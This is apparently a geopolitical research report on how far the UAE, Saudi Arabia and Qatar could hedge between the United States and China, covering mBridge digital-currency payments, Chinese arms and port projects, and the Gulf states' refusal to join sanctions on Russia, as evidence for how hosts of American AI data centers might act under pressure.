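mBridge is a shared computer ledger on which banks in different countries pay each other in digital money that their central banks issue. The central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the UAE developed it from 2021 with the Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based institution that central banks own. Macau's service opened in June 2026, according to Fujian Daily's *福建省进一步拓宽闽澳数字货币跨境应用场景* (2026).

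| Body | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS | Member since 2024 | Invited in 2023, has not joined | Not a member |
| SCO | Partner | Partner | Partner |
| mBridge | Central bank takes part | Trial ended in May 2025 | Central bank does not take part |

Qatar has an indirect link to CBETS, a separate Chinese platform for cross-border payments in digital yuan. Qatar branches of Chinese banks were among the first 26 institutions to sign up, according to Xinhua's *接入首批金融机构 数字人民币跨境服务迎来最新进展* (2026).

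### How a payment avoids New York

Suppose an importer in Dubai owes a Chinese manufacturer 100 million yuan, or about 54 million dirhams. On mBridge, the payment could work like this:

1. The importer's bank takes 54 million dirhams from the importer's account.
2. The bank gives up the same amount from its reserves at the Central Bank of the UAE, which issues digital dirhams to the bank's wallet on mBridge.
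3. The bank swaps the digital dirhams for digital yuan with another bank on the platform. A program makes both transfers at the same instant, so neither bank can pay and receive nothing.
4. The bank sends the digital yuan directly to the manufacturer's bank in China.
5. The Chinese bank exchanges the digital yuan for ordinary reserves at China's central bank and credits the manufacturer.

Each central bank decides which of its country's banks may use mBridge, as Yicai's *穆长春：央行数字货币重塑跨境支付* (2026) explains. A transfer on the platform can take seconds, while a payment through a chain of banks usually takes one to three working days, according to Shanghai Securities News' *数字人民币借“桥”出海提速* (2026).

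If the importer paid in dollars instead, the money would normally pass through American banks. The table shows which points of American control mBridge removes.

| Point of control | Dollar payment | mBridge payment |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in the middle | American banks must block parties under US sanctions | No American bank is needed |
| Final settlement | Usually in New York | On the central banks' shared ledger |
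| Messages between banks | Usually through SWIFT, a Belgian network that has cut off banks under Western pressure | On mBridge itself |
| Secondary sanctions | Washington can penalize either bank | Washington can penalize either bank |

The last row matters most, because almost every large bank needs dollars for its other business. In 2024, after Washington threatened foreign banks that financed Russia's war industry, large Chinese banks delayed or refused many Russian payments, including some in yuan. American officials have put similar pressure on Gulf banks over Russian business. An Emirati bank that used mBridge to evade sanctions would still risk losing its accounts in New York.

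This threat might weaken in a US-China confrontation. If Washington had already cut the big Chinese banks off from dollars, they would have little left to lose by handling Emirati payments. Emirati banks would still have dollar business to protect, unless Washington had cut them off too.

Relying on mBridge during a crisis would also expose the UAE to pressure from Beijing, because China's central bank issues the digital yuan and could stop Chinese banks from accepting payments from Abu Dhabi.

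A country can also bypass New York's banks without mBridge. China's older yuan payment system, CIPS, handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, and First Abu Dhabi Bank, the UAE's largest, became a direct participant in 2025. Compared with CIPS, mBridge mainly adds speed, lower fees and settlement in central-bank money.

### How much protection the UAE gets

mBridge began continuous live operation in June 2024. By the end of 2025 it had carried almost 500 billion yuan of payments in total, and 49 commercial banks had used it, 21 of them foreign, according to Yicai. The total passed 600 billion yuan ($88.6 billion) by late June 2026, as Wu (2026), in *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform’s largest transfers yet*, reports. But Zhu (2026), in *突破6000亿元！中国银行接连落地多笔百亿级“货币桥”跨境交易*, credits the same sum to Bank of China alone, in which case the platform's total must be higher.

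The digital yuan accounted for about 95 percent of the value transferred on mBridge in an Atlantic Council count published in early 2026. But the largest single transfer so far, in July 2026, was in Hong Kong dollars, according to Wu.

By Wu's figures, the platform has handled payments averaging about $44 billion a year since June 2024. The UAE's foreign trade in goods and services was worth about $1.4 trillion in 2024, so even if every mBridge payment had been for Emirati trade, the platform would have handled only 3 percent of that trade. The real share must be much smaller. The transactions that Chinese banks publicize are mostly those of Chinese companies, which use the platform to buy foreign firms, repay foreign debts or collect export earnings. In June a single Bank of China client sent 11.3 billion yuan abroad, about a tenth of the value of all payments the platform handled in the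 first half of 2026.

Present volumes may understate what the network could do in an emergency, since it can evidently handle very large payments. A better test is how much the UAE could buy if Washington froze its dollars. In the most favorable case, China would pay for all its Emirati imports in yuan, and no bank would fear American penalties. In 2024 China bought about $36 billion of goods from the UAE and sold it about $66 billion, according to Chinese customs data. At that rate:

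- The UAE would earn yuan worth $9 billion in three months.
- Its usual purchases from China over the same period would cost $16.5 billion.
- The yuan it earned would therefore cover a little over half of them.
- The UAE could also draw on its swap line with China's central bank, which is worth 35 billion yuan, or about $5.2 billion. That would raise the share to about 86 percent, but only once.

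The UAE could therefore keep importing most Chinese goods throughout a short confrontation. It would have no yuan left for Indian rice or European medicines, even if the sellers accepted the currency. Its net dollar assets of roughly $1 trillion would stay frozen, because a payment network can't recover savings that another government has blocked.

The UAE also can't easily build up yuan, because it spends far more in China than it earns there and would have to buy yuan with its dollars. Saudi Arabia is better placed, because it sold China about $57 billion of goods in 2024 and bought about $50 billion, but its central bank has never made a real payment on mBridge.

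### Why two participants left mBridge

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announced its withdrawal from mBridge in October 2024. Agustín Carstens, who then ran the BIS, said the project had "graduated" after four years and the central banks could continue on their own. He denied that politics had played any part and said the BIS did not work with countries under sanctions.

The timing suggests that politics may have played a part. A week earlier, Russia had hosted a BRICS summit where it promoted payment systems outside the dollar, and the United States had reportedly lobbied the Bank for International Settlements to leave (Ma 2026, *China suffers another setback in effort to de-dollarize global finance*). The official explanation is also plausible, because the bank sets up experimental projects for others to take over, and mBridge had begun live payments that June. Either way,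 mBridge lost the sponsor that had made it look like a neutral technical project.

Saudi Arabia's departure from mBridge became public only in September 2026. The Saudi central bank says its role was always limited. It became an observer in June 2023, alongside more than 25 institutions, including the European Central Bank and a branch of the US Federal Reserve. It then ran a trial without real money that ended on May 13, 2025, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *المركزي السعودي: مشاركتنا في "إم بريدج" انتهت في 2025 وفق الخطة* (2026).

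President Trump arrived in Riyadh on a state visit the same day. No public evidence connects the two events, and one source told the Financial Times that it would be "inaccurate to draw any wider inference" about American pressure. Another said that the Saudi central bank wanted to end its public involvement but still engages with the project discreetly, according to Ya Libnan's *Saudi Arabia quits China-led mBridge digital currency project, FT reports* (2026). If so, Riyadh is keeping its knowledge of the project while avoiding the political problems of open participation.

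### Preparation for a break, or cheap signals?

Those who see real preparation can argue that payment systems take years to build. mBridge took more than three years to go from launch to continuous live payments, so a state that waited for a freeze before joining would be too late. Low volumes are to be expected if nobody has needed the insurance yet. The UAE also sent China 50 million dirhams over the platform in January 2024, and it stayed after the Bank for International Settlements left. Ma reports that Alisha Chhangani of the Atlantic Council thinks mBridge is unlikely to challenge the dollar's dominance directly but may erode it gradually.

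The opposing view is that the Gulf states get attention from both powers while giving up almost nothing. Steffen Hertog of the London School of Economics told Reuters that BRICS was "not yet a body coherent enough to provide public goods" such as currency cooperation (TimesLIVE, 2025).

BRICS' record supports Hertog's argument. Its development bank, which the UAE joined in 2021, suspended new business in Russia days after the invasion of Ukraine, even though Russia is a founding member. The founders' emergency reserve fund lends in dollars, and a member can draw most of its share only if it has an International Monetary Fund program.

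BRICS membership did not protect the UAE from Iran either, a fellow member that attacked it in 2026. At the September summit, negotiators settled on a declaration that would condemn unilateral aggression but probably name no country, according to *BRICS agrees to joint declaration in test of unity despite Mideast tensions* (Singh, Acharya and Sharma, 2026). BRICS works by consensus, so it could hardly do more when Iran and the UAE both had to agree.

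Saudi Arabia's hesitation to join BRICS is the most informative evidence, because joining could have damaged its relations with Washington. In January 2025 Trump threatened BRICS countries with 100 percent tariffs if they backed a rival to the dollar. Riyadh was also negotiating nuclear and technology deals with Washington and did not want to risk American anger, according to TimesLIVE. It chose to remain a guest, which suggests that it valued the American deals more than BRICS membership, at least in 2025.

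BRICS and SCO membership is weak evidence of how a host government would act under pressure. mBridge gives the UAE a real but limited way around sanctions, and taking part would make sense even for a government with no fear of them, because faster and cheaper payments help a country that trades so much with China. An Emirati ruler considering whether to cut off an American data center would still have to expect severe financial damage if Washington retaliated, and mBridge would reduce that damage only slightly.

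### What would show a change

Large yuan reserves would be stronger evidence that a Gulf state is insuring itself against sanctions than any membership. If the UAE's central bank moved a tenth of its $258 billion in reserves into yuan held in China, the country could pay for nearly five months of imports from China without any new income. Central banks often keep the currencies of their reserves secret, so an assessor may have to infer such a shift from falling holdings of US government bonds. That inference can be wrong, since a government might also sell bonds to pay for war repairs.

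Long-term oil contracts settled on mBridge would be easier to detect. At $70 a barrel, the UAE's sales of 900,000 barrels a day to China would be worth about 156 billion yuan a year, enough to raise mBridge's average annual volume by about half. A single cargo would be weak evidence of a wider switch to yuan, since a Chinese company bought one shipment of Emirati liquefied gas in yuan in 2023 and no general switch followed. Regular yuan sales would also make a threat like the one Emirati officials made in April 2026 more credible.

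For Saudi Arabia, the signs to watch for are formal entry into BRICS despite an American objection and real payments on mBridge. The kingdom's swap line with China, worth 50 billion yuan, was due to expire in November 2026. Replacing it with a line several times larger would be another sign, but a routine renewal would mean little.

The clearest warning that a Gulf government was preparing to live under sanctions would be if it set up a bank with no dollar business and gave it yuan to pay for food and medicine. China long used the Bank of Kunlun for Iranian oil money, and continued to after Washington cut the bank off from the American financial system in 2012, because Kunlun had few other dollar dealings to lose.

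## Chinese arms, ports and diplomacy in the Gulf

The arms trade ties all three hosts much more closely to Washington than to Beijing. Between 2021 and 2025, the United States supplied 42 to 77 percent of each host's arms imports, while China supplied no more than about 3 percent. Saudi Arabia and the UAE bought armed drones from China, and Saudi Arabia also bought ballistic missiles, mostly after Washington had refused to sell them an equivalent. When Iran attacked the Gulf states in 2026, they defended themselves with American interceptors, while China offered diplomacy.

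### How to read an arms purchase

An arms purchase is good evidence of alignment only if the buyer had a choice. A government that buys a Chinese weapon after Washington refuses to sell it a similar one shows that it wants the weapon, but not that it prefers China. It also matters how long the weapon will tie the buyer to its supplier. An air force might replace a drone after ten years, whereas a fighter jet can serve for more than thirty and needs the maker's parts and software throughout. A purchase that the buyer hides from Washington is more worrying than an open one, because it shows a willingness to deceive its main protector.

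The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps the standard record of arms deliveries. The table shows the main suppliers for 2021–2025, from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026).

| Share of arms imports | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77% | 48% | 42% |
| Second supplier | Spain, 9.5% | Italy, 21% | France, 18% |
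| Third supplier | France, 4.6% | Britain, 17% | South Korea, 10% |
| China, at most | About 1% | About 1% | About 3% |

The last row gives an upper limit on China's share of each host's arms imports. According to SIPRI, China supplied only 0.3 percent of the Middle East's arms imports in those years, and the row assumes that each host received all of those Chinese arms. SIPRI counts major weapons by volume, not price, and can miss secret deliveries.

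Qatar and the UAE buy about half their weapons from countries other than the United States, mostly American allies. This gives them some protection against an American embargo without making them dependent on China.

### Why the Gulf bought Chinese drones

The United States and six allies created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Members agree to refuse almost all exports of systems that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. These restrictions cover drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper. China is not a member. The UAE bought China's Wing Loong-2 drone after Washington refused to sell it an armed Predator, according to The Economist's *Predator pricing*.

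American law requires Washington to preserve Israel's military advantage over its neighbors, which Defense One (2024) describes as another reason Gulf states turned to China. Chinese drones were also cheaper, arrived sooner and came with fewer restrictions on their use, as Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026) explains.

The table lists the main known purchases. Most of the figures come from Segev (2026), in *Chinese Defense Exports to the Middle East*.

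| Host | Chinese weapon | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Wing Loong-1 armed drone | 2013–2017 | 25 |
| UAE | Wing Loong-2 armed drone | Late 2010s | 15 |
| UAE | L-15 training jet | 2023 | 12 |
| Saudi Arabia | CH-4 armed drone | From 2014 | A handful at first |
| Saudi Arabia | Wing Loong-2 armed drone | 2017–2022 | 50 |
| Saudi Arabia | DF-3 ballistic missile | 1987–1988 | 30 to 50 |
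| Saudi Arabia | DF-21 ballistic missile | 2007 | Unknown |
| Qatar | BP-12A short-range missile | On parade in 2017 | Unknown |

Qatar is not known to have bought armed Chinese drones.

Announced drone deals have overstated what China later delivered. In 2017 Saudi media reported an order for 300 drones worth about $10 billion, according to AIN's *Saudi Arabia Buying and Building Chinese Armed Drones* (2017), but only 50 had arrived by 2022. That record is a reason for caution about a March 2026 report that China will build a $5 billion factory in Jeddah to make 48 Wing Loong-3 drones a year. Neither government has confirmed the report.

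If the factory is real, it would be better evidence of a Saudi preference for China than the earlier purchases, because Riyadh has had a better chance of buying American drones since Washington loosened its interpretation of the missile rules in 2020. A factory would also bring Chinese engineers to the kingdom for years.

Chinese weapons have not always worked well in the region. American inspectors found in 2019 that only one of Iraq's ten CH-4 drones could fly missions, because of maintenance problems. A Chinese anti-drone laser called Silent Hunter struggled in tests in the Saudi desert. Saudi Arabia reportedly bought the laser partly to protect its American Patriot air defense batteries, so the Chinese weapon supplemented an American one.

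### The missiles Saudi Arabia hid from Washington

In the 1980s Saudi Arabia asked for American Lance missiles and F-15E fighters, but Washington refused under Israeli pressure, according to FlightGlobal. The kingdom then turned to China, with which it did not yet have diplomatic relations, and bought DF-3 missiles that could reach any part of the Middle East. The Los Angeles Times' *Threat to Mideast Military Balance* reports that American analysts believe the two governments agreed on the sale in 1986.

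The first missiles arrived in 1987, hidden among Chinese weapons that Saudi Arabia was buying for Iraq. American intelligence noticed them only in January 1988, when Chinese workers began helping to build the bases, according to NTI's *Saudi Rattles Its Saber*. The deal cost $3 billion to $3.5 billion, and Chinese military personnel came to maintain the missiles and train Saudi crews, according to USCC's *China's Reported Ballistic Missile Sale to Saudi Arabia*. When the State Department revealed the sale in March 1988, it said the Saudis had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

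Saudi Arabia was not changing sides when it bought the DF-3s, since it asked American troops to defend it against Iraq two years later. But it had kept the deal secret for over a year. A secret agreement to give Chinese customers time on an AI cluster would be harder to detect, because it would not require missile bases that satellites could photograph.

Saudi Arabia consulted Washington before its next purchase. According to Newsweek (2014), CIA and Saudi air force officers worked out in 2007 how the kingdom would acquire newer Chinese missiles, which Segev identifies as DF-21s. Riyadh therefore learned that it could buy some Chinese weapons without damaging relations with Washington if it asked first.

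Segev also cites a 2022 American report that China was helping Saudi Arabia produce its own missiles. The Soufan Center suggests that Saudi leaders want domestic production so that no foreign supplier can cut them off. That would fit the idea of hedging as insurance, but the kingdom might depend on Chinese technicians for years before it could produce missiles alone.

Qatar displayed its Chinese BP-12A missiles in December 2017, six months after Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt imposed an embargo on it. The missiles have a range of a few hundred kilometers, enough to reach parts of the neighboring states. Qatar probably wanted them to deter its neighbors, so the purchase is weak evidence of how it would act in a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

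### How American weapons bind a host for decades

A country that buys an American fighter jet also needs American spare parts, software updates, bombs and training. Its pilots and mechanics spend years learning the aircraft, and its commanders plan around what it can do. Segev calls the Middle East a "captive market" for this reason. A government that switched to Chinese jets would need many years to rebuild its air force around them.

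Air defense creates an even closer tie, because radars, launchers and command centers must exchange data within seconds. Washington has warned its partners that American systems would not work with Chinese communications equipment. A host that bought Chinese air defenses would probably have to run them separately from its American ones, which would raise the risk of missing an attack or shooting down its own aircraft.

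According to SIPRI, all six Gulf monarchies relied on American air defenses, including the Patriot and THAAD systems that stop ballistic missiles, against Iran's attacks in 2026. Each interception has probably used several defensive missiles. The maker of the Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor could produce about 620 in 2025, so at two per target, a year's output would stop only about 310 incoming missiles. The company plans to raise production to about 2,000 a year, but not until 2032.

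Supplying interceptors gives Washington leverage that works quickly when a host country is under attack. If Iran were firing at Abu Dhabi and the UAE had disconnected an American data center, a delay in resupply that would hardly matter in peacetime could become dangerous within days. Washington would hesitate to use this leverage, because the interceptors also protect American troops and the data centers themselves.

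A war with China would further weaken Washington's position in the Gulf, since American forces in the Pacific would need the same interceptor missiles. SIPRI already expects the United States to put its own stocks ahead of exports. A Gulf state that doubted it would receive more interceptors would have less reason to help Washington.

The UAE is buying more American weapons while looking for other suppliers. Washington notified Congress of about $8.6 billion in possible sales to the UAE after the war began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). The UAE also accepted an Israeli air defense battery with Israeli crews, and its state arms company is developing an integrated air defense system with South Korea.

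### The suspected Chinese base at Khalifa Port

In 2016 a subsidiary of COSCO, a Chinese state shipping company, signed a $738 million agreement to build a container terminal at Khalifa Port, near Abu Dhabi. The deal gave China the right to manage the terminal for 35 years, according to CSIS's *Dire Straits*. A 2017 Chinese law requires shipping companies to help resupply the country's military on certain missions abroad, so a commercial terminal can have military uses even where China has no base.

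In spring 2021 American intelligence agencies concluded that China was secretly building a military facility inside a port near Abu Dhabi. Middle East Eye's *UAE halts construction at Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi* reports that they had detected a huge hole for a multi-story building. CNN (2021) reports that they had also seen ships that looked like merchant vessels but were of a type China's military uses to intercept signals. American officials disagreed about how much the UAE knew.

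President Biden raised his concerns with Mohammed bin Zayed, now the UAE's president, in May and August 2021, and the UAE stopped the work. The Middle East Institute cites a report that it stopped only after Washington threatened to end the F-35 sale. Anwar Gargash, an Emirati diplomatic adviser, confirmed the halt that December. He said the buildings "were not military facilities" but that it would be foolish to ignore an ally's concerns.

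The Atlantic Council's *China's basing quest in the Gulf* says that construction may have resumed. American intelligence documents that leaked in 2023 described a walled compound for Chinese military storage, possibly with new connections to water and power, according to the South China Morning Post. Emirati officials said they had found no evidence for the original accusation.

Around 2020, the UAE refused a request from American officials to enter part of Zayed Military City, a base in Abu Dhabi. American intelligence later assessed that Chinese military personnel were at the base, two former officials said in Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*. They would not explain the basis for that assessment or say what the Chinese personnel were doing. The refusal alone is weak evidence, since any government keeps some military areas closed to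 foreigners.

The port case is good evidence that the UAE will give up a particular Chinese project when Washington objects and can withhold something the UAE wants, but much weaker evidence that the UAE will avoid similar projects afterwards. If the UAE removed Chinese users from an AI cluster under American pressure, an assessor should therefore ask whether inspectors could return a year later.

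### Why the UAE did not get the F-35

After the UAE established relations with Israel in 2020, Washington promised it F-35 stealth fighters. The UAE signed for up to 50 jets and 18 Reaper drones in January 2021, in the last hours of the first Trump administration. The whole package, including munitions, was worth $23 billion. The Biden administration paused the sale for review, partly because of Emirati ties to China.

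Its concerns included the suspected base and Huawei. A stealth aircraft is hard to see on ordinary radar, but phone masts constantly send out radio signals that bounce off passing aircraft. In principle, receivers in a phone network could collect those reflections and help China learn how to detect the F-35. When asked in 2022 why the sale had stalled, Barbara Leaf, the senior American diplomat for the Middle East, referred to "a list of things" in the UAE's ties with China.

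The UAE withdrew its acceptance of the sale in 2021. That December, it suspended the talks and ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France, so it could refuse Washington's conditions without turning to China for jets. Washington and Abu Dhabi have negotiated occasionally since then without reaching an agreement. The threat to withhold the American jets may have worked at the port but not on Huawei because abandoning one building site was far cheaper than replacing phone networks.

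Washington has since treated Saudi Arabia more generously. In September 2026 it approved the sale of 48 F-35s to the kingdom for $24.3 billion, despite intelligence warnings that China might gain access to the technology, according to Reuters' *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Morganbesser's *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale* (2026) reports that Congress still had to review the sale and was likely to resist it.

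Saudi Arabia has Chinese missiles, a Huawei cloud region and Huawei equipment in one of its phone networks. If Saudi Arabia receives the jets without giving any of these up, the UAE will have less reason to believe future American ultimatums about Chinese technology. The sale would be more reassuring if Washington had privately obtained strict security conditions.

### Could China protect the Gulf instead?

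China's main claim to be a peacemaker in the Gulf rests on an agreement that Saudi Arabia and Iran reached in Beijing in March 2023. They restored diplomatic relations, which Riyadh had cut in 2016, and promised to respect each other's sovereignty. Iraq and Oman had hosted earlier rounds of talks. Beijing has presented the agreement as proof of its global standing, according to Rumley (2024).

China did not promise to defend Saudi Arabia or Iran, or to punish either for breaking their agreement. The agreement helped improve relations for about three years, while both governments wanted calm. It did not stop Iran from attacking Saudi Arabia in 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

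On March 11, 2026, the UN Security Council voted 13 to 0 to condemn Iran's attacks on its neighbors, with China and Russia abstaining (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*). China could have vetoed the resolution but let it pass. It said the text did not give a balanced account of the war's root cause (Li, 2026, *China abstains on UN move against Tehran*).

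In July China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a ceasefire, the protection of civilian sites and safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz. He also supported "genuine strategic autonomy" for the Gulf states, according to Xinhua's *China backs Gulf strategic autonomy, calls for dialogue and ceasefire* (2026). This in effect encourages them to rely less on Washington, but Fu did not offer them Chinese protection.

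In May the United States imposed sanctions on several Chinese companies for providing satellite images that Iran used in strikes on American forces and facilities in the region. Other Chinese companies kept shipping engines, batteries and computer chips that Iran could use in drones. This help would make China a doubtful protector for a country that Iran was attacking, though it does not prove that Beijing ordered it.

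China has influence over Iran that Washington lacks, because it is Iran's biggest trading partner and buys its oil. By late July, Gulf governments were asking Beijing to use that influence to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea, according to *Can China restrain Iran?* (Nakhoul and Azhari, 2026). China responded cautiously and avoided military involvement. Gulf oil exports recovered in September to their highest level since the war began, but it is unclear whether Chinese pressure contributed.

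China's influence over Iran may matter more to an American data center than Chinese arms sales. In a confrontation over AI, Beijing could offer to restrain Iran if a Gulf state restricted American computing, or hint that it would stop trying if the state refused. The offer would tempt a host that was running out of interceptors, but only if the host believed that China could restrain Iran. After the 2026 war, it has little reason to believe that.

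## The refusal to join sanctions on Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States asked its Gulf partners to help isolate Moscow. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all declined to impose sanctions, and Dubai became a main outlet for Russian business. The UAE later shut down a Russian bank and agreed to restrict exports of military electronics, but only after Washington began threatening particular companies. This episode is the closest recent parallel to a US-China crisis, because Washington wanted its partners to take sides against a great power.

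### Votes at the United Nations

The UAE was on the Security Council when Russia invaded Ukraine. On February 25, 2022, the United States and Albania proposed a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw. The UAE abstained, along with China and India, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*. The Emirati ambassador, Lana Nusseibeh, called the result "a foregone conclusion", since Russia had a veto, and said diplomatic channels had to stay open.

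Three days later Russia voted for a resolution the UAE wanted, which extended an arms embargo to the whole Houthi movement in Yemen. The Houthis had fired missiles and drones at Abu Dhabi that January. Diplomats suspected that the two governments had traded votes, but nobody has proved it.

The table shows how the three states voted on the main resolutions. Saudi Arabia and Qatar were not on the Security Council in 2022, so the first row covers only the UAE.

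| Date | Purpose | For, against, abstaining | Gulf hosts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Demand withdrawal (Security Council) | 11, 1, 3 | UAE abstained | For |
| March 2022 | Demand withdrawal | 141, 5, 35 | For | For |
| April 2022 | Suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93, 24, 58 | Abstained | For |
| October 2022 | Reject Russia's annexations | 143, 5, 35 | For | For |
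| February 2025 | Condemn the invasion | 93, 18, 65 | Abstained | Against |
| February 2026 | Call for a ceasefire | 107, 12, 51 | Abstained | Abstained |

In 2022 the three states condemned Russia in a vote that had no practical effect. But in April of that year they abstained on the resolution that suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council (UN News, *UN General Assembly votes to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council*, 2022). Many other countries did the same.

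The Gulf states' UN votes on Ukraine since 2025 are poor evidence of willingness to defy Washington, because American policy changed. In February 2025 the Trump administration urged countries to vote against Ukraine's resolution, and the Gulf states abstained to prioritize dialogue, according to Arab News' *UN General Assembly backs EU over US in rival resolutions* (2025). They gave a similar reason a year later, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* (2026). Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026) found that support for Ukraine in these votes has also fallen gradually worldwide.

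Neutrality made the Gulf states useful as mediators. Gulf News' *UAE mediation secures exchange of 540 Russia-Ukraine captives* (2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine had exchanged 8,537 captives through Emirati mediation by October 2026. Saudi Arabia hosted American-Russian talks in Riyadh, and Qatar helped return Ukrainian children from Russia. Washington benefited from some of this work, which gave it a reason to tolerate the refusal to impose sanctions. A Gulf state that wanted to mediate between Washington and Beijing would also have a reason to appear even-handed about the American data centers it hosts.

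### How the Gulf profited

The UAE says it follows UN sanctions, according to OODA Loop's *Western officials visit UAE in efforts to halt exports to Russia*. This policy doesn't require it to sanction Russia, which can veto any UN sanctions on itself. China has the same veto, so a Gulf government that followed this policy would never have to sanction China.

Russian money and companies moved quickly to the UAE. Many sanctioned Russians seem to have expected lenient treatment there because of President Mohammed bin Zayed's long relationship with Moscow, according to The Soufan Center. Russian nationals have founded 13,500 companies in the UAE, and Russian investment there exceeds $25 billion, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

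Dubai also took over trade that had left London and Geneva. Britain and other Western countries banned new Russian gold in 2022, and Russian customs records show 75.7 tonnes going to the UAE in the first year of the war, up from 1.3 tonnes in 2021. Traders of Russian oil set up in Dubai too, and one network, Coral, became a leading middleman. In June 2026 a Dubai court froze up to $704 million belonging to two traders linked to Coral and 13 other people and companies, according to The Moscow Times' *Суд Дубая заморозил более $700 млн выручки компаний* (2026). The court was acting on a lawsuit by a former adviser to the head of Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, rather than enforcing sanctions.

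Saudi Arabia profited by roughly doubling its imports of discounted Russian fuel oil in the second quarter of 2022 and burning it in power stations, which left more Saudi crude to sell abroad. Kingdom Holding, a Saudi investment company, put about $500 million into Russian energy firms around the start of the invasion. Qatar's sovereign fund kept its nearly 20% stake in Rosneft.

The next table compares the UAE's trade with Russia before the war, during the war's first two years, and since then. American pressure became public in March 2023.

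| Trade | Before the war | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, Emirati figures | About $2 billion in 2020 | About $11 billion in 2023 | $11.5 billion, then about $12 billion |
| Total, Russian figures | About $5 billion in 2021 | $9 billion in 2022 | $14 billion in 2025 |
| Electronic parts sent to Russia | Under $40 million in 2021 | $283 million in 2022 | No comparable figure |
| Microchips sent to Russia | $1.6 million in 2021 | $24.3 million in 2022 | No comparable figure |

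The electronics figures in Today in the Markets (2023) come from the Free Russia Foundation's analysis of Russian customs data. Microchips were only about 0.3 percent of total trade in 2022, but Russia needed them for missiles and drones.

The totals do not show whether American pressure worked. Trade grew by about 4 percent in 2025 according to Emirati figures, but by half according to the Russian deputy prime minister quoted in KazanForum's *Denis Manturov Holds Talks in the UAE* (2026). The Emirati figures are also hard to reconcile with each other, since Zawya reports growth of up to 75 percent in the first half of that year. Some may include oil while others exclude it.

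### The oil cut of October 2022

On October 5, 2022, OPEC+, a group of oil exporters that includes Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Russia, announced that it would cut its production target by 2 million barrels a day. American congressional elections were five weeks away, and President Biden had visited Saudi Arabia in July, partly to ask for more oil. The Saudi government later disclosed that it had refused an American request to delay the cut by a month. Qatar had left OPEC in 2019 and took no part in the decision.

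The White House accused OPEC+ of aligning itself with Russia, whose war depended on oil income. Riyadh replied that its reasons were purely economic. Oil prices partly support that defense, because they fell from about $93 a barrel on the day of the announcement to $86 at the end of the year, despite the production cut. A week after the announcement, all three Gulf states voted to condemn Russia's annexations, and Saudi Arabia then promised Ukraine $400 million in aid.

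The cut is therefore good evidence that Riyadh would put its own income ahead of an urgent American request, but weak evidence that it favored Moscow. Biden promised "consequences", but no serious public penalty followed. In November his administration told an American court that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had immunity from a lawsuit over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. A Saudi official could reasonably conclude that refusing Washington had done the kingdom very little harm.

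### Where the UAE gave way

Washington had more success when it threatened individual banks and traders with secondary sanctions, penalties on foreign firms that deal with a party the United States has sanctioned. In March 2023 Elizabeth Rosenberg, a senior Treasury official, called the UAE a "country of focus" because it was selling Russia goods with battlefield uses, according to Middle East Eye.

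The UAE acted fastest in the case of MTS Bank, a Russian bank it had licensed in 2022. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the bank on February 24, 2023. About five weeks later, the Emirati central bank canceled MTS Bank's license, citing the sanctions risk, Semafor reports.

Limits on sensitive goods took longer. American, British and European officials visited the UAE in September 2023 to discuss chips reaching Russia and also looked into purchases of Nvidia's AI chips, according to Digital Watch's *Western officials visit UAE to discuss sanctions over chips exports to Russia*. That November, almost 21 months after the invasion, the European Commission told EU governments that the UAE had agreed to restrict re-exports of goods with military uses, according to Report's *UAE agrees to curb key re-exports to Russia* (2023). The UAE gave up little, because such goods were only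 a fraction of its trade with Russia, as Airfreight News notes.

It is unclear how well the restrictions worked. Western officials returned in spring 2024 to ask for detailed trade records. An Emirati official said preliminary data showed no exports of the banned goods so far that year, according to Euromaidan Press (2024), but no independent figures confirm this. Pressure had measurable effects elsewhere. Turkey's exports of high-priority goods to Russia fell by 78 percent in a year, to $13.5 million in the three months to August 2024, according to S&P Global (2024). Shipments through Hong Kong fell by only 28 percent in early 2024, according to The Standard's *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing*.

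A restriction in one country can also push the trade into another. In the first ten months of 2023, Russia imported $8.77 billion of priority battlefield goods, only 10 percent less than before the sanctions, according to the KSE Institute (2024) in Kyiv.

In December 2023 Biden signed an order that let the Treasury cut foreign banks off from the American financial system for handling significant payments for Russia's war industry. Reuters reported the following March that First Abu Dhabi Bank and Dubai Islamic Bank had suspended several accounts linked to trade in Russian goods. They did so without any new Emirati law.

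Western governments have also sanctioned individual Emirati companies. In January 2024 the United States sanctioned Hennesea Holdings, a shipowner with 18 vessels, and the EU was still targeting firms in the UAE in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cracks down on oil sanctions evasion* (2026). But a new company under another name can often replace a sanctioned trader. The UAE issued about 2,000 business licenses to Russian-founded firms in 2025.

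### Testing the pattern

The three governments stayed formally neutral and let their companies profit from the gap left by Western sanctions. The UAE then partly complied where secondary sanctions could hurt it. The timing supports this reading, since general appeals to join sanctions failed for more than four years, while sanctions on one bank brought a response in five weeks.

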